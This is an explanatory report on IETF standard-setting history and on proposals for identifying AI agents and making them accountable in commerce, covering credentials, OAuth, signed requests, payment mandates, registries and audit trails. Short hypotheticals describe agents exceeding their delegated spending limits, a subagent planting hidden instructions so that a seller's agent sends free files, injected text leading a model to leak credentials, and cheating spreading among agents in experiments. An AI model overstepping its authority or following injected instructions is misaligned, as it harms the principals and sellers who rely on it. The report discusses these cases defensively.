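Simcoe looked for this effect at the IETF itself in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012). The IETF took longer and longer to produce standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business, but the technology was also getting more complicated. To separate the two causes, Simcoe compared standards with the informational and experimental documents that working groups also write. These go through a similar process, but companies have less to gain from their wording. He used participants' email addresses to estimate how commercial each group was. Groups with more commercial participants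 took longer over standards, without a matching delay in their other documents. The comparison isn't perfect, since companies may bring their hardest problems to the standards track, but the gap is hard to explain by complexity alone.

### MARID and Microsoft's patents

In early 2004 the IETF formed a working group called MARID to choose one way for a domain to list the servers allowed to send its mail. The candidates included SPF and Microsoft's Caller ID for E-mail. Their supporters combined the two into a proposal called Sender ID, but still disagreed about which address a receiving server should check. SPF checked the envelope address, while Microsoft wanted to work out a responsible sender from the message's headers, which are closer to what the recipient sees.

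Microsoft had also applied for patents on its method. It offered a free licence, but each software maker had to get one from Microsoft and could not pass the rights on. Open-source licences let anyone copy and modify a program, so the terms conflicted. In September 2004 the Apache Software Foundation and the Debian project, which both distribute open-source software, refused to implement Sender ID. Much of the world's mail ran on open-source servers, so a standard that those servers couldn't use was unlikely to be widely adopted. Later that month Ted Hardie, the area director responsible, closed the group, about six months after it had started.

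In 2006 the IETF published both SPF and Sender ID as experiments, and warned that they could interpret the same DNS record in conflicting ways. A 2012 review found that few people used Sender ID, and the IETF made SPF a Proposed Standard in 2014. By then domain owners had already widely adopted SPF, while the IETF had not yet chosen between the two.

Commercial interest doesn't always stop a group from agreeing. Yahoo and Cisco merged their competing signature designs into DKIM before asking the IETF to standardise it, and the working group published the standard within about a year and a half. The IETF still handles patents mainly through disclosure. The slides for IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) repeat the rule that anyone who knows their employer holds a relevant patent must disclose it or stay out of the discussion. Disclosure gives a group early warning of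 a dispute like Microsoft's, but doesn't force the patent holder to offer acceptable terms.

### DMARC outside the committee

PayPal, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and other companies avoided a committee fight over DMARC by designing it among themselves, and they published the specification in January 2012. They had similar interests, since all of them either suffered from forged mail or had to filter it. The volunteers who ran mailing lists had no part in the agreement, though they later had to deal with much of the disruption caused by Yahoo's "reject" policy.

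The IETF formed a DMARC working group in 2014, with mailing lists high on its agenda. The original specification became an RFC in 2015 through the independent submissions channel, whose editor can publish documents without IETF consensus. Readers could easily mistake it for an IETF standard because it had an RFC number. The version Herr and Levine edited replaced it as a Proposed Standard on May 19, 2026, more than fourteen years after the companies first published DMARC and more than two years after Google began requiring it from bulk senders.

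Its advice on mailing lists came too late to change what most receivers do. A committee that agrees only after everyone has deployed a protocol can still describe better behaviour, but it has much less chance of getting that behaviour adopted.

### Do Not Track

In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, formed a group to standardise Do Not Track, a signal that a browser sends to ask websites not to track its user. The signal was trivial to design, but participants could not agree on what a website receiving it should stop doing. Advertisers were willing to stop showing targeted ads, while privacy advocates wanted them to stop collecting most of the data.

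Microsoft made the dispute worse in 2012 by announcing that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default setting did not express a user's choice. The main advertising trade group left the talks in 2013. The W3C closed the working group in January 2019 because too few websites and browsers had adopted the specification and there was little sign that more would.

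Farrell and Saloner's model assumes that everyone prefers agreement to failure. Advertisers did not, and they had no reason to concede, because without a standard they could go on tracking people as before. Browser makers also had no way to check whether a website that received the signal obeyed it. A similar signal, Global Privacy Control, has done better in California, where the law requires companies to treat it as a request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims that it had ignored such requests, among other violations.

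A standard that made it easy to trace an agent's owner would help honest sellers and their buyers. But a seller of bad data who profits from being hard to trace may, like the advertisers, prefer to have no standard.

### From a side meeting to three BoFs

Work on agents sped up in November 2025 at the IETF's meeting in Montreal, where 125 people attended an informal side meeting on agent communication in person and about as many joined online. Its organisers argued on the IETF blog that a standard with many contributors usually spreads further than one from a single vendor. In January 2026, Raggett (2026) described their proposed charter to a W3C mailing list. At the time, the organisers expected to use A2A as the baseline for an IETF protocol.

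Many other groups had proposals. In March 2026 the IETF held a birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session called CATALIST in Shenzhen to sort through them. According to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, it was meant to survey agent work at the IETF, the W3C, the Linux Foundation and the mobile standards body 3GPP, and identify what the IETF could take on. The session could not form a working group.

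The IETF then received four requests for sessions at its July meeting in Vienna. It accepted three: agentproto, on communication between agents; DAWN, on how agents find one another; and DMSC, on collaboration through gateways. It declined the fourth, AUDIT, on tracing what agents had done.

### The agentproto vote that wasn't a vote

By July the proposal for agentproto no longer took A2A as its baseline. Its backers now wanted a session layer underneath MCP and A2A to track long interactions across several agents and kinds of media. In their example, a traveller tells an agent to cancel a hotel but keep a flight, and the instruction has to reach the right agents at several companies without disturbing the rest of the trip. They also wanted a framework explaining how the session layer would fit with other groups' work on identity, authorization and discovery.

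The organisers asked for a show of hands on eight questions, which IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) reports.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
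| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a working group form with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

These counts were not binding. The chairs still had to confirm any consensus on the mailing list, where people who missed the meeting could take part. Under Resnick's account of rough consensus, the 154 to 51 majority matters less than whether somebody answered the objections of the 51.

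The results also look contradictory. If the same 210 people answered the questions about scope and about forming a group, at least 68 of them wanted a group based on a charter whose scope they thought was wrong. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the presenters, cautioned that a person could call the scope incorrect just because it was incomplete. Supporting a group "based on" the charter also didn't rule out rewriting the charter first.

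The discussion shows why 124 people could reject the scope without agreeing on another. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest set of new building blocks needed for agents to work together. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the framework, while Jonathan Rosenberg defended it as a way to understand how the layers fit. Mark Nottingham asked why the protocol should keep track of an interaction when the agents at each end could do it. Altanai Bisht objected to completely excluding the security of agents' behaviour and wanted the protocol to carry signals that could help applications detect misuse.

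Ted Hardie, who had closed MARID 22 years earlier, proposed a compromise, a protocol for passing context between parties. Context here means the information that lets each agent identify which task a message belongs to. He thought this protocol would look less like a replacement for MCP and A2A, and several later speakers built on his proposal.

Far fewer people offered to implement the protocols than to write about them. The organisers added the implementation question during the session and only 110 people answered it, so some of the gap may reflect confusion or fatigue. Many IETF participants also write specifications without working on products. Even so, 42 volunteers is a small number for a body that has long described its approach as "rough consensus and running code".

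Most of the people who wanted the work don't maintain today's protocols. Nine people backed the request that Krishnan submitted in *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026). Eight of them worked for Huawei, Cisco, Nokia, Alibaba or China Mobile, rather than for Anthropic, which created MCP, or Google, which created A2A. The backers promised to coordinate closely with both projects, and somebody from MCP proposed a change to the charter. But Santosh Pallagatti asked what would motivate those communities to rebuild their protocols on a new IETF layer when they already handled sessions and context at scale. This is the early adopter's problem that Ozment and Schechter described.

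### A narrower charter for DAWN

DAWN started out more ambitiously. Some speakers at its BoF on July 21 discussed searching the whole internet for, for example, an agent that can translate French to English. Rosenberg called discovery on that scale unsolvable, and Eric Rescorla called it implausible. Jari Arkko proposed limiting the work to finding something offered by a party that the searcher already knows and trusts.

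The proposed charter excluded trust, but others did not see how to leave it out. Usama Sardar pointed out that agents found across the internet might be malicious, and Steven Mih worried that agents without a domain name would become second-class citizens. Éric Vyncke, the area director, told the meeting that a narrow scope was essential and that he was unsure whether a working group would result, according to the IETF's minutes.

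The steering group began its review in late August, and area director Roman Danyliw blocked the draft charter on August 31. According to the IETF's ballot record, he asked how discovery "between organizations" differed from discovery on the internet, and whether a group required only to "consider" security properties could ignore them.

The approved charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (October 22, 2026), addresses both points. Across the public internet, it covers only cooperating parties that have a trust relationship, such as a company and its customers. It requires the group to protect the integrity of the information exchanged. It excludes searching the wider internet, managing agents' identities and evaluating whether an agent is trustworthy.

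Narrowing the scope probably saved the group, which formed three months after its area director doubted it would. But the narrower scope excludes the freight company's search for an unfamiliar seller, because DAWN will help an agent find only the agents of companies it already knows. IETF's *WG Action* sets a milestone of December 2027 for the group to send its protocol to the steering group, more than two years after the side meeting in Montreal.

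### Gateways and audit trails

DMSC had a slower start. The IETF declined its first request, according to Wang (2026) in *Dynamic Multi-agents Secured Collaboration (DMSC)*, last updated in February. Wang told the CATALIST session that DMSC's supporters included people from Huawei, Alibaba, China Telecom and IBM. They wanted agents in different networks to work together through gateways. A gateway would show what the agents behind it can do, forward requests to them and apply policies. The July session could only diagnose gaps in existing protocols, and forming a working group was not an option.

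If such gateways became common, their operators could refuse requests from agents without credentials, as Gmail refuses unauthenticated bulk mail. That might make an identity standard spread quickly. It would also give the operators the kind of power over strangers that the people who ran early blocklists had.

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) dealt most directly with accountability. It argued that auditing what happened and establishing who was responsible is harder when agents act across several services and organisations. The IETF declined the request on July 6, two weeks before the Vienna meeting.

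Participants at the agentproto BoF in Vienna kept returning to the question of who is responsible for an agent. Naveed Ihsanullah said that sessions end and credentials expire, but an audit is useful only if it can identify who was responsible for the agent. He asked whether the group would treat a lasting record of ownership as something it needed or assume that someone else would supply it. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would cover ownership for the purpose of legal liability. The organisers planned to leave identity and authorization to two existing working groups: WIMSE, which deals with the identities of running software, and OAuth, which deals with permission to act for a user. Kathleen Moriarty noted that people had already found OAuth a poor fit for agents.

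Dividing the work this way keeps each group's task manageable, and the IETF has built most of its protocols from separate parts. But somebody has to check that the parts together cover the whole problem. DAWN excludes the evaluation of trust, agentproto's proposed charter excludes agents' behaviour, and Ihsanullah asked about a record that would outlast the credentials WIMSE and OAuth handle.

AUDIT got a session at the IETF's next meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026. The agenda allotted time to the difference between logging and auditing, to privacy, and to three examples: an individual user, a company buying cloud services, and audits of audio and text. Half an hour went to open discussion of a draft charter, and presenters could not pitch their own technical solutions. Agentproto had no such clear result. DAWN's charter lists it among the groups to coordinate with, but that does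 not mean the steering group had approved an agentproto charter.

### The faster route, and whether to wait

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Both protocols had users before the IETF held its side meeting. A project's maintainers can publish a new version once they agree on it, without first obtaining a charter or answering every objection from the public.

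The difference in speed was visible during the agentproto BoF. While its backers argued for a standard session layer, Maxwell Gerber pointed out in the chat that the next version of MCP would remove sessions. Rosenberg took MCP's difficulties with sessions as evidence that a new protocol was necessary, but developers may equally have tried sessions at that level and decided to manage without them.

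Grace Rachmany asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework, given how fast AI was changing. Waiting also hurts companies that already trade through agents, since DAWN's protocol is not due for review until late 2027 and will not help them judge strangers. The MARID committee spent months on its problem and produced nothing, and the Do Not Track effort failed after more than seven years.

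The best argument for waiting comes from DMARC. The companies that wrote it moved quickly because they left out people who would have objected, and those people then spent a decade working around the result. An open process might have found the mailing-list problem before Yahoo's change, when it was easier to fix. Agent protocols could cause similar unforeseen problems for small sellers or for people whose data agents pass around. Cullen Jennings, one of agentproto's backers, told the BoF that some uses of agents may not be possible with reasonable security today, and saw the IETF's rigour on security and privacy as a reason to do the work there.

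Stephen Farrell suggested that others first show that agents can pass complicated authorization information safely, and that the IETF could then fill the remaining gaps. This resembles both the mixture of committee and market that Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found best and the history of SPF, which spread on its own merits and later became a standard. But SPF was fairly simple, and a domain owner could correct a bad record in minutes. If thousands of companies build their agents around one way of passing authority, the IETF may discover a flaw in it only after they are no longer willing to change.

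## How an agent could be identified and someone held responsible

Companies and developers already offer several ways to identify agents, but these don't all identify the same thing. When the data seller receives an order, the seller could learn which software sent it, which running copy of that software, which company operates the agent, or which company the agent acts for.

### What an agent's name refers to

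Suppose the freight company's agent starts a subagent to buy the arrival times. A different developer built the subagent, a specialist purchasing firm runs it, and it exists for ninety seconds.

| What a name could identify | The first agent | The subagent | What the seller could do with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A planning program | A purchasing program | Watch for that program's known faults |
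| Running copy | One that started on Monday | One that lasts ninety seconds | Trace a single order |
| Operator | The cloud platform | The purchasing firm | Ask for logs, or ask it to stop the agent |
| Principal | The freight company | The freight company | Send a bill, or sue |

If the subagent requests ten thousand free samples, blocking that instance achieves nothing because it has already stopped running. Blocking the software would turn away every other company that uses it. Blocking the purchasing firm would also hurt its honest customers, though it would give the firm a reason to control the dishonest ones. Blocking the freight company makes sense if it ordered the abuse, but is unfair if the purchasing firm's software was at fault.

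Engineers from two IETF working groups discussed part of this problem in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026) recounts in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that they had not always distinguished a piece of software from a particular instance of it. She adds that knowing which software made a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it, and that an agent can prove its authority without naming the person who granted it.

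A draft by Bu (2026), *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, lists other claims that designers tend to treat as one. For example, a company's identifier does not prove that a particular copy of its agent is running, and an unbroken session does not prove that anyone delegated authority. One credential can carry several claims, but Bu wants designers to specify who checks each one, how recent it must be and what happens if the check fails.

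### Credentials for a running copy

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), Kasselman, Lombardo and other engineers from six companies, including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, propose identifying agents with tools that companies already use for other software. They treat an agent as a "workload", an engineering term for a running program. According to the IETF's minutes, they told a working group in June that agents are software, so they can build on existing work.

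In one scheme, a purchasing firm's systems give a subagent an identifier, such as spiffe://purchasing.example/agents/73. Here, purchasing.example names a trust domain, a set of systems that rely on the same issuer. The issuer checks how and where the agent is running, then signs a credential that links the identifier to a public key. The credential soon expires, and the firm's systems renew it automatically if the agent is still running. The agent authenticates by signing part of its exchange with the other party with the matching private key, so a thief who copies only the credential usually can't use it.

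The software around the language model does the signing, and the model never sees these credentials. If it did, a hidden instruction in a product description might cause it to reveal them. Kasselman and colleagues also reject permanent API keys, the passwords that many programs use today, because anyone who copies one can use it until somebody notices.

The agent gets permission through OAuth, the standard behind the buttons that let one website use a person's account on another. A freight company employee logs in to an authorization server and approves the agent's request, and the server issues an access token. The token identifies the agent, the employee or company it acts for, the service that should accept it and the actions it permits. The receiving service checks that the token is genuine, is current and covers the request.

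That works well if the service trusts the server that issued the token. When the two companies use different authorization servers, the agent first exchanges its token for a signed grant, then presents the grant to the seller's server, which issues its own token. But the seller's server must already trust whoever signed the grant. Two companies with a contract can arrange this in advance, but the freight company and the data seller have never dealt with each other. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) likewise says that existing mechanisms suit one trust domain and a few steps of delegation, but do not adequately limit or verify authority that agents keep passing on across company boundaries.

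A token also doesn't show whether the order is what the company wanted. Somebody has to turn "forecast delays at three ports" into "spend up to $40 on data" before the agent asks for permission, and Kasselman and colleagues' proposal doesn't cover that step. Under their proposal, a user's click to confirm a purchase in the agent's own chat window does not count as authorization. The authorization server must obtain the approval itself, for example through a notification on the user's phone.

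### Signed web requests and agent cards

A seller that has no arrangement with the purchasing firm can still check where a request came from. Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is developing, lets automated software sign its web requests much as DKIM lets a mail server sign a message. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. The purchasing firm publishes its public keys at a web address. Its agent adds to each request a signature that covers at least the name of the site it is contacting, and a header with the address of the keys. The seller fetches the keys and checks the signature.

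A valid signature proves that somebody who holds one of those keys signed that part of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. An attacker who intercepts a signed request may also be able to resend it until the signature expires, unless the seller tracks the requests it has already received.

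The web address serves as the agent's name, so the purchasing firm can replace its keys without losing its record, and the seller can limit or block requests by address. But the firm can also abandon the address and start again with one that has no record. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. They also warn sites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, since most web requests have none. Email authentication also began by tolerating unsigned messages, but large mailbox providers later stopped tolerating them from bulk senders.

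Buyers need to identify sellers too. Under the A2A protocol, the data company publishes an agent card, a file that gives its agent's name, provider, skills, address and accepted forms of authentication. The company can sign the card, though A2A does not require it to. The buyer's agent can check that the card came from the seller's domain and that nobody has altered it. But the seller wrote the description, so a signed card listing "verified arrival times for 400 ports" proves only that the seller made that claim.

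*Registry and Signature Agent card* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a separate proposal for Web Bot Auth, describes a similarly named "Signature Agent Card". The card would let the owner of an automated visitor declare its purpose and how often it is likely to send requests. These declarations would also be the owner's own claims.

### Signed permission to pay

Web Bot Auth doesn't show a seller that anyone agreed to the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates to show this. In the original design, if a person is present at the purchase, the merchant signs a list of the items and the price, and the buyer approves it with a key on a phone or other device. If nobody will be present, the buyer signs an intent mandate in advance describing what the agent may buy and within what limits. The bank and the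 card network receive a separate payment mandate showing that an agent was involved.

For the dataset order, a freight company manager might sign an intent mandate to buy recent ship arrival times at three ports for up to $40 by Friday. The seller can check the signature, price limit and deadline, but has to judge whether last month's arrivals count as "recent". It also has to know that the signing key belongs to someone allowed to spend the company's money, so it needs to trust whoever issued the manager's credential.

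The card networks provide that trust through registration. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses web signatures like those of Web Bot Auth, but the merchant checks them against the keys of agents that Visa has approved. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token that only a particular registered agent can use, within limits the cardholder has set. Unlike a web address, registration allows a network to remove an agent from its scheme. The drawback is that the network decides which agents may take part.

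A mandate is useful evidence if the freight company later denies authorizing the order, but it doesn't help if the file is fabricated, because the company did agree to buy it.

### Public registries for identity, reputation and validation

ERC-8004, a standard for agents on blockchains, is meant to show buyers how a seller has behaved before. Its identity, reputation and validation registries are programs on a blockchain that anyone can read, and no company decides who may register. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the design.

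In the identity registry, each agent has a number and a transferable digital token that shows who owns the entry. The token points to a file stored elsewhere, which lists the agent's services and the addresses where other software can reach it. The owner can name a wallet to receive payments, but must provide a signature from that wallet to show that its holder agrees. If the owner sells the token, the registry erases the wallet address so that payments don't go to the wrong party.

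The entry therefore keeps its number when it changes owners, and past ratings stay attached to that number. A data seller with a good record could sell its entry to a fraudster. Data buyers who checked could see that the token had been transferred, but the registry would still show the old ratings.

In the reputation registry, a client gives an agent a numerical score and up to two labels for what the score measures, such as uptime or success rate. The client can withdraw the score later, but the record remains visible and is marked as withdrawn. Anyone can attach a reply. The client can also link to a file with more detail, including optional proof that it paid the agent.

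The registry rejects ratings from wallets that own or operate the agent being rated, but an owner can open another wallet in seconds and rate the agent from there, as in Douceur's Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues found signs of large-scale coordinated fake reviewing once people began to use the registry. Scores are also hard to compare, because one client's 95 might be a percentage of successful orders while another's might be a response time.

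In the validation registry, the most ambitious of the three, an independent validator records whether an agent's finished work passed a check. The validator could put up money that it loses if its verdict is false, then repeat the work. Or it could verify a mathematical proof, or a statement from secure hardware, that a particular program ran correctly. The standard lets users choose a more expensive check when more money is at risk.

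These checks work best when a computer can repeat the job or verify its result. A validator can confirm that a program correctly averaged the arrival times in a file, but it would need port records or another independent source to confirm that the ships arrived. If the file sold for $40, that second check could easily cost more than the file.

### Linking an instruction to an action

When something goes wrong in a delegation chain, each company's logs usually show only its own part. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. To claim a refund, she needs to know which of the three agents departed from her request.

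They propose four types of record. In the dataset order, these would be:

- an interaction record of the employee's request for a forecast;
- a delegation record in which the first agent allows the subagent to buy one file for up to $40;
- an authorization transition record if the employee later raises the limit to $60;
- an action record of the order, which the seller's system makes from the request it received.

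These records carry the same trace number, and each points to the event that led to it. An auditor who finds a $400 order can follow the links backwards. If the delegation record gives a limit of $40, the subagent exceeded its authority. If the limit is $400 but the employee approved only $40, the first agent passed on authority it didn't have.

Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that the agent may be lying, so they also use the seller's record. An independent service should store the evidence. The service can also submit each record to an append-only log, which issues a receipt. Nobody can then secretly change the record or deny that it existed when the receipt was issued, but the receipt doesn't prove that the record was accurate.

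The design doesn't help if the seller refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. With the invented file, the records might all accurately show that the freight company asked for data, delegated $40 and received a file, without showing that the data was made up. A digital fingerprint of the file would at least stop the seller from claiming later that it had sent a different one, and the buyer could then compare the contents with port records.

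The system also works only if services can carry the necessary information. Commenting on the proposal on an IETF mailing list, engineer Kieran Sweeney asked for guidance on chains in which some services use cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. This matters for shopping because most of the agent orders in Forter's data went through shops' ordinary web pages.

### Responsibility after the credential expires

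Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft, but somebody may need to assign responsibility long after they expire. Suppose the subagent hid an instruction in its messages that made the seller's agent send it free files every hour, and the seller noticed three weeks later. The subagent ran for ninety seconds, and its credential expired within the hour. The seller's log contains the name spiffe://purchasing.example/agents/73, but a court can't connect that name to the freight company unless the purchasing firm still has a record of who agent 73 was working for.

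At the agentproto BoF, Naveed Ihsanullah objected that WIMSE and OAuth deal with "runtime credentials, not a durable owner". The IETF's draft minutes record no direct reply. The next speaker talked about how to define "AI agent".

Kasselman and colleagues require logs that reveal any tampering and that record each agent's identifier, the party it acted for and the action it requested, but they let each company decide how long to keep them. Kühlewind and Birkholz want records that remain after the agent is gone and that list the original user first in the delegation chain. Their examples label that user "user-123", so someone still has to keep a record of which person or company the label refers to.

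A lasting owner could be a company with a registration number or a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators already use. The operator would record which agents acted for that company and when, and keep the record for as long as someone could bring a claim. The agent's credential would not need to last that long. An independent party would have to hold a copy of the record, because the operator might go out of business or refuse to open its records. The company might also be a shell with no money, in which case the seller would know whom to sue but could not recover anything.

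### Who is bound by the contract

Contract law has dealt with automated orders for decades without treating the software as a party. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has adopted, lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. A federal law of 2000 also recognises such contracts if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. UETA's official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the result. The drafters foresaw that software might act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

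If a human buyer spends $400 when the freight company allowed $40, the company may escape the contract by showing that the buyer had no authority, unless it had led the seller to believe otherwise. It is less clear that a company can use this defence when its software overspends. A court that sees the agent as a tool may decide that the company placed the order itself and configured the tool badly. A limit that the seller can read, such as one in a mandate, would protect the company better than a private instruction to its agent.

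UETA gives some relief for mistakes, mainly to an individual who presses the wrong key when dealing with another party's automated system and gets no chance to correct the error. It was not written for cases where an agent misinterprets its own principal's instructions.

The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, which in the dataset order would most naturally be the freight company rather than the cloud platform. Under an optional article, the other party can't rely on an action that this person could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the action was unexpected.

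That article fits the case of a seller who hides an instruction to reorder the file every hour. The orders came from the freight company's system, but the seller knew the company didn't expect them, so the seller couldn't enforce them. The article would probably not help the company if its agent ordered the wrong file through an ordinary error that the seller had no way to notice. A model law also has no force until a state enacts it.

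Courts have so far shown little interest in holding software itself responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The sum was only about 800 Canadian dollars, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) also treats the business using an agent as the legal principal, but points out that the agent may rely on a model, a data provider, a wallet and other agents, each run by a different company. The freight company may therefore have to pay the seller and then find out which of its suppliers, if any, must compensate it.

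### Chargebacks and final payments

Card payments offer a cheaper remedy than a lawsuit. If the freight company pays by card and receives an invented file, it can ask its bank for a chargeback, usually within about 120 days. The bank takes back the $40 through the card network, and the seller can send evidence to contest this. American law gives consumers further rights, including a $50 limit on liability for unauthorized credit card use, but it is unsettled how these rules apply to someone who willingly gave a card to an agent that then overspent.

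The threat of chargebacks can make selling invented files unprofitable. Suppose a seller charges $40 for a file that cost nothing to invent, and loses the $40 plus a $20 fee whenever a buyer disputes the charge and wins. If a share d of buyers do this, the seller earns 40 − 60d dollars per sale on average. Cheating is profitable until two-thirds of buyers win disputes, so the refund and fee alone are a weak deterrent when many buyers never check their files. But card networks also penalise merchants with too many disputes, and a seller that loses its merchant account loses all its card sales.

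Buyers can cheat as well. The freight company could keep a good file, claim that it was worthless and get its money back, and the seller could not recover the data. A signed mandate would let the seller disprove a claim that nobody authorized the order, but not a false complaint about quality.

An x402 payment is final once it settles on the blockchain, and the protocol has no dispute procedure. This protects honest sellers from false complaints but leaves buyers dependent on voluntary refunds. A third party could hold the money until the buyer accepts the file, but someone would then have to judge disputes, and in Milgrom and colleagues' model, small claims get heard only if appeals are very cheap. Many x402 payments are below ten cents, and almost any human review would cost more than that. Buyers will probably have to accept occasional losses on these payments and limit how much an agent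 can spend with an unfamiliar seller.

### Tracking the people behind agents

Records that make agents accountable can also expose the people who use them. Flanagan compares a person who visits several airline websites with one who instructs an agent to find a flight. The instruction might reveal a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the traveller wants to hide from her employer. No company handling the request needs all of this, but a shared identifier could let several of them piece it together.

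Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that the objection applies to their own design. The trace number that lets an auditor link the records also lets services link an agent's activities, and often its user's. Even a log entry that contains only a digital fingerprint shows that something happened at a certain time.

They suggest giving each service a different identifier for the same agent. The data seller might know the buyer as K7 and a map seller might know it as P2, so the two could not use the identifiers to match their records. The data seller could still recognise K7 when it returned. But if K7 cheated the data seller, the map seller would have no reason to distrust P2, because the privacy measure stops sellers from sharing the information that a common reputation depends on. Separate identifiers also provide little protection when the buyer pays both sellers from the same wallet on a public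 blockchain, because anyone can see the two payments.

A buyer can also show that a trusted party vouches for it without revealing who it is. Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, can do this with blind signatures, the technique that Friedman and Resnick proposed for pseudonyms. An issuer that has checked the freight company gives it a token to show the seller, and even the issuer can't tell later which customer used the token. This works well for limiting how many free samples each customer can request, but it leaves the seller with nobody to pursue after a serious fraud.

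For larger orders, the agent could send its principal's name in encrypted form that only an auditor can read. The seller would keep the encrypted name and give it to the auditor in a dispute. An issuer would have to certify that the name was genuine, since otherwise a fraudster could encrypt a false one. This preserves most of the accountability while hiding the buyer's identity from the seller in ordinary dealings, but users have to trust the auditor not to reveal names without good reason.

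The privacy objection is much stronger for people than for companies. The freight company would normally put its name on an invoice and loses little by identifying itself to the data seller, unless the purchase reveals its plans to a competitor. An individual who asks an agent about housing or illness has much more to lose. Meunier and Major recommend that signing keys represent a company or role rather than a particular person. If a large platform signs for all its users, a site can't tell them apart by the signature, but it may blame the whole platform for what one user does.

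### What is already in use

The parts of this system are at very different stages.

| Mechanism | Who vouches for the agent | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workload credentials | Its operator's issuer | In use within companies; the IETF's formats are drafts |
| OAuth permission | An authorization server | Widely used for other software; the guidance for agents is a draft |
| Web Bot Auth | Whoever controls the web address | Some operators already sign requests; the standard is a working-group draft |
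| A2A agent cards | The agent's own provider | Part of a released protocol; signing is optional |
| AP2 mandates | The buyer, and whoever issued the buyer's credential | Published specification |
| Visa and Mastercard schemes | The card network | Launched, for approved agents |
| ERC-8004 identity and reputation | The agent's owner and its reviewers | Live since early 2026 |
| ERC-8004 validation | Independent validators | No confirmed deployment on the main blockchains by May 2026 |
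| AUDIT records | Several parties and an independent recorder | An individual draft |

A draft can be in use before it becomes a standard. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, checks such signatures. According to the IETF's meeting notes, its formats for workload credentials were in working-group last call, the stage for final objections, in July.

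Proposals for agents' permissions have multiplied so quickly that two independent ones are both called AAuth. According to *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), one, by Dick Hardt, has gone to the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, and the other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. An IETF working group is also developing a framework called AIMS, a name that Kasselman and colleagues use for their own model.

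If the data seller accepts cards, the freight company could already use a registered agent and pay by card, which would give it a named counterparty and a way to dispute the charge. If the seller accepts only x402, the company can verify the seller's domain and perhaps look up some ratings, but it has no comparable way to get its $40 back.

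## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Registries, signed permissions and audit records give agents information about one another, but the agents still have to act on it. To study how they do this, researchers have put groups of language models into simple games and simulated markets. The models easily agree on conventions, but they keep to a norm much less reliably when some of them could gain by breaking it. In some experiments, cheating spread from agent to agent.

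### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its last five interactions, but it wasn't told that it belonged to a group or which agent it was facing.

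With each of the four models tested, groups of agents settled on a single letter, and with three of the models they did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents agreed at a similar speed.

The shared letter in the naming game is a convention, not a norm, because no agent could gain by using a different letter once the others had agreed. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) similarly objects that rewarding agents for matching is already known to produce conventions. Trading agents could probably agree on a date format or a default currency this way. But a data seller can gain by sending a file of made-up data, and the naming game includes no such temptation.

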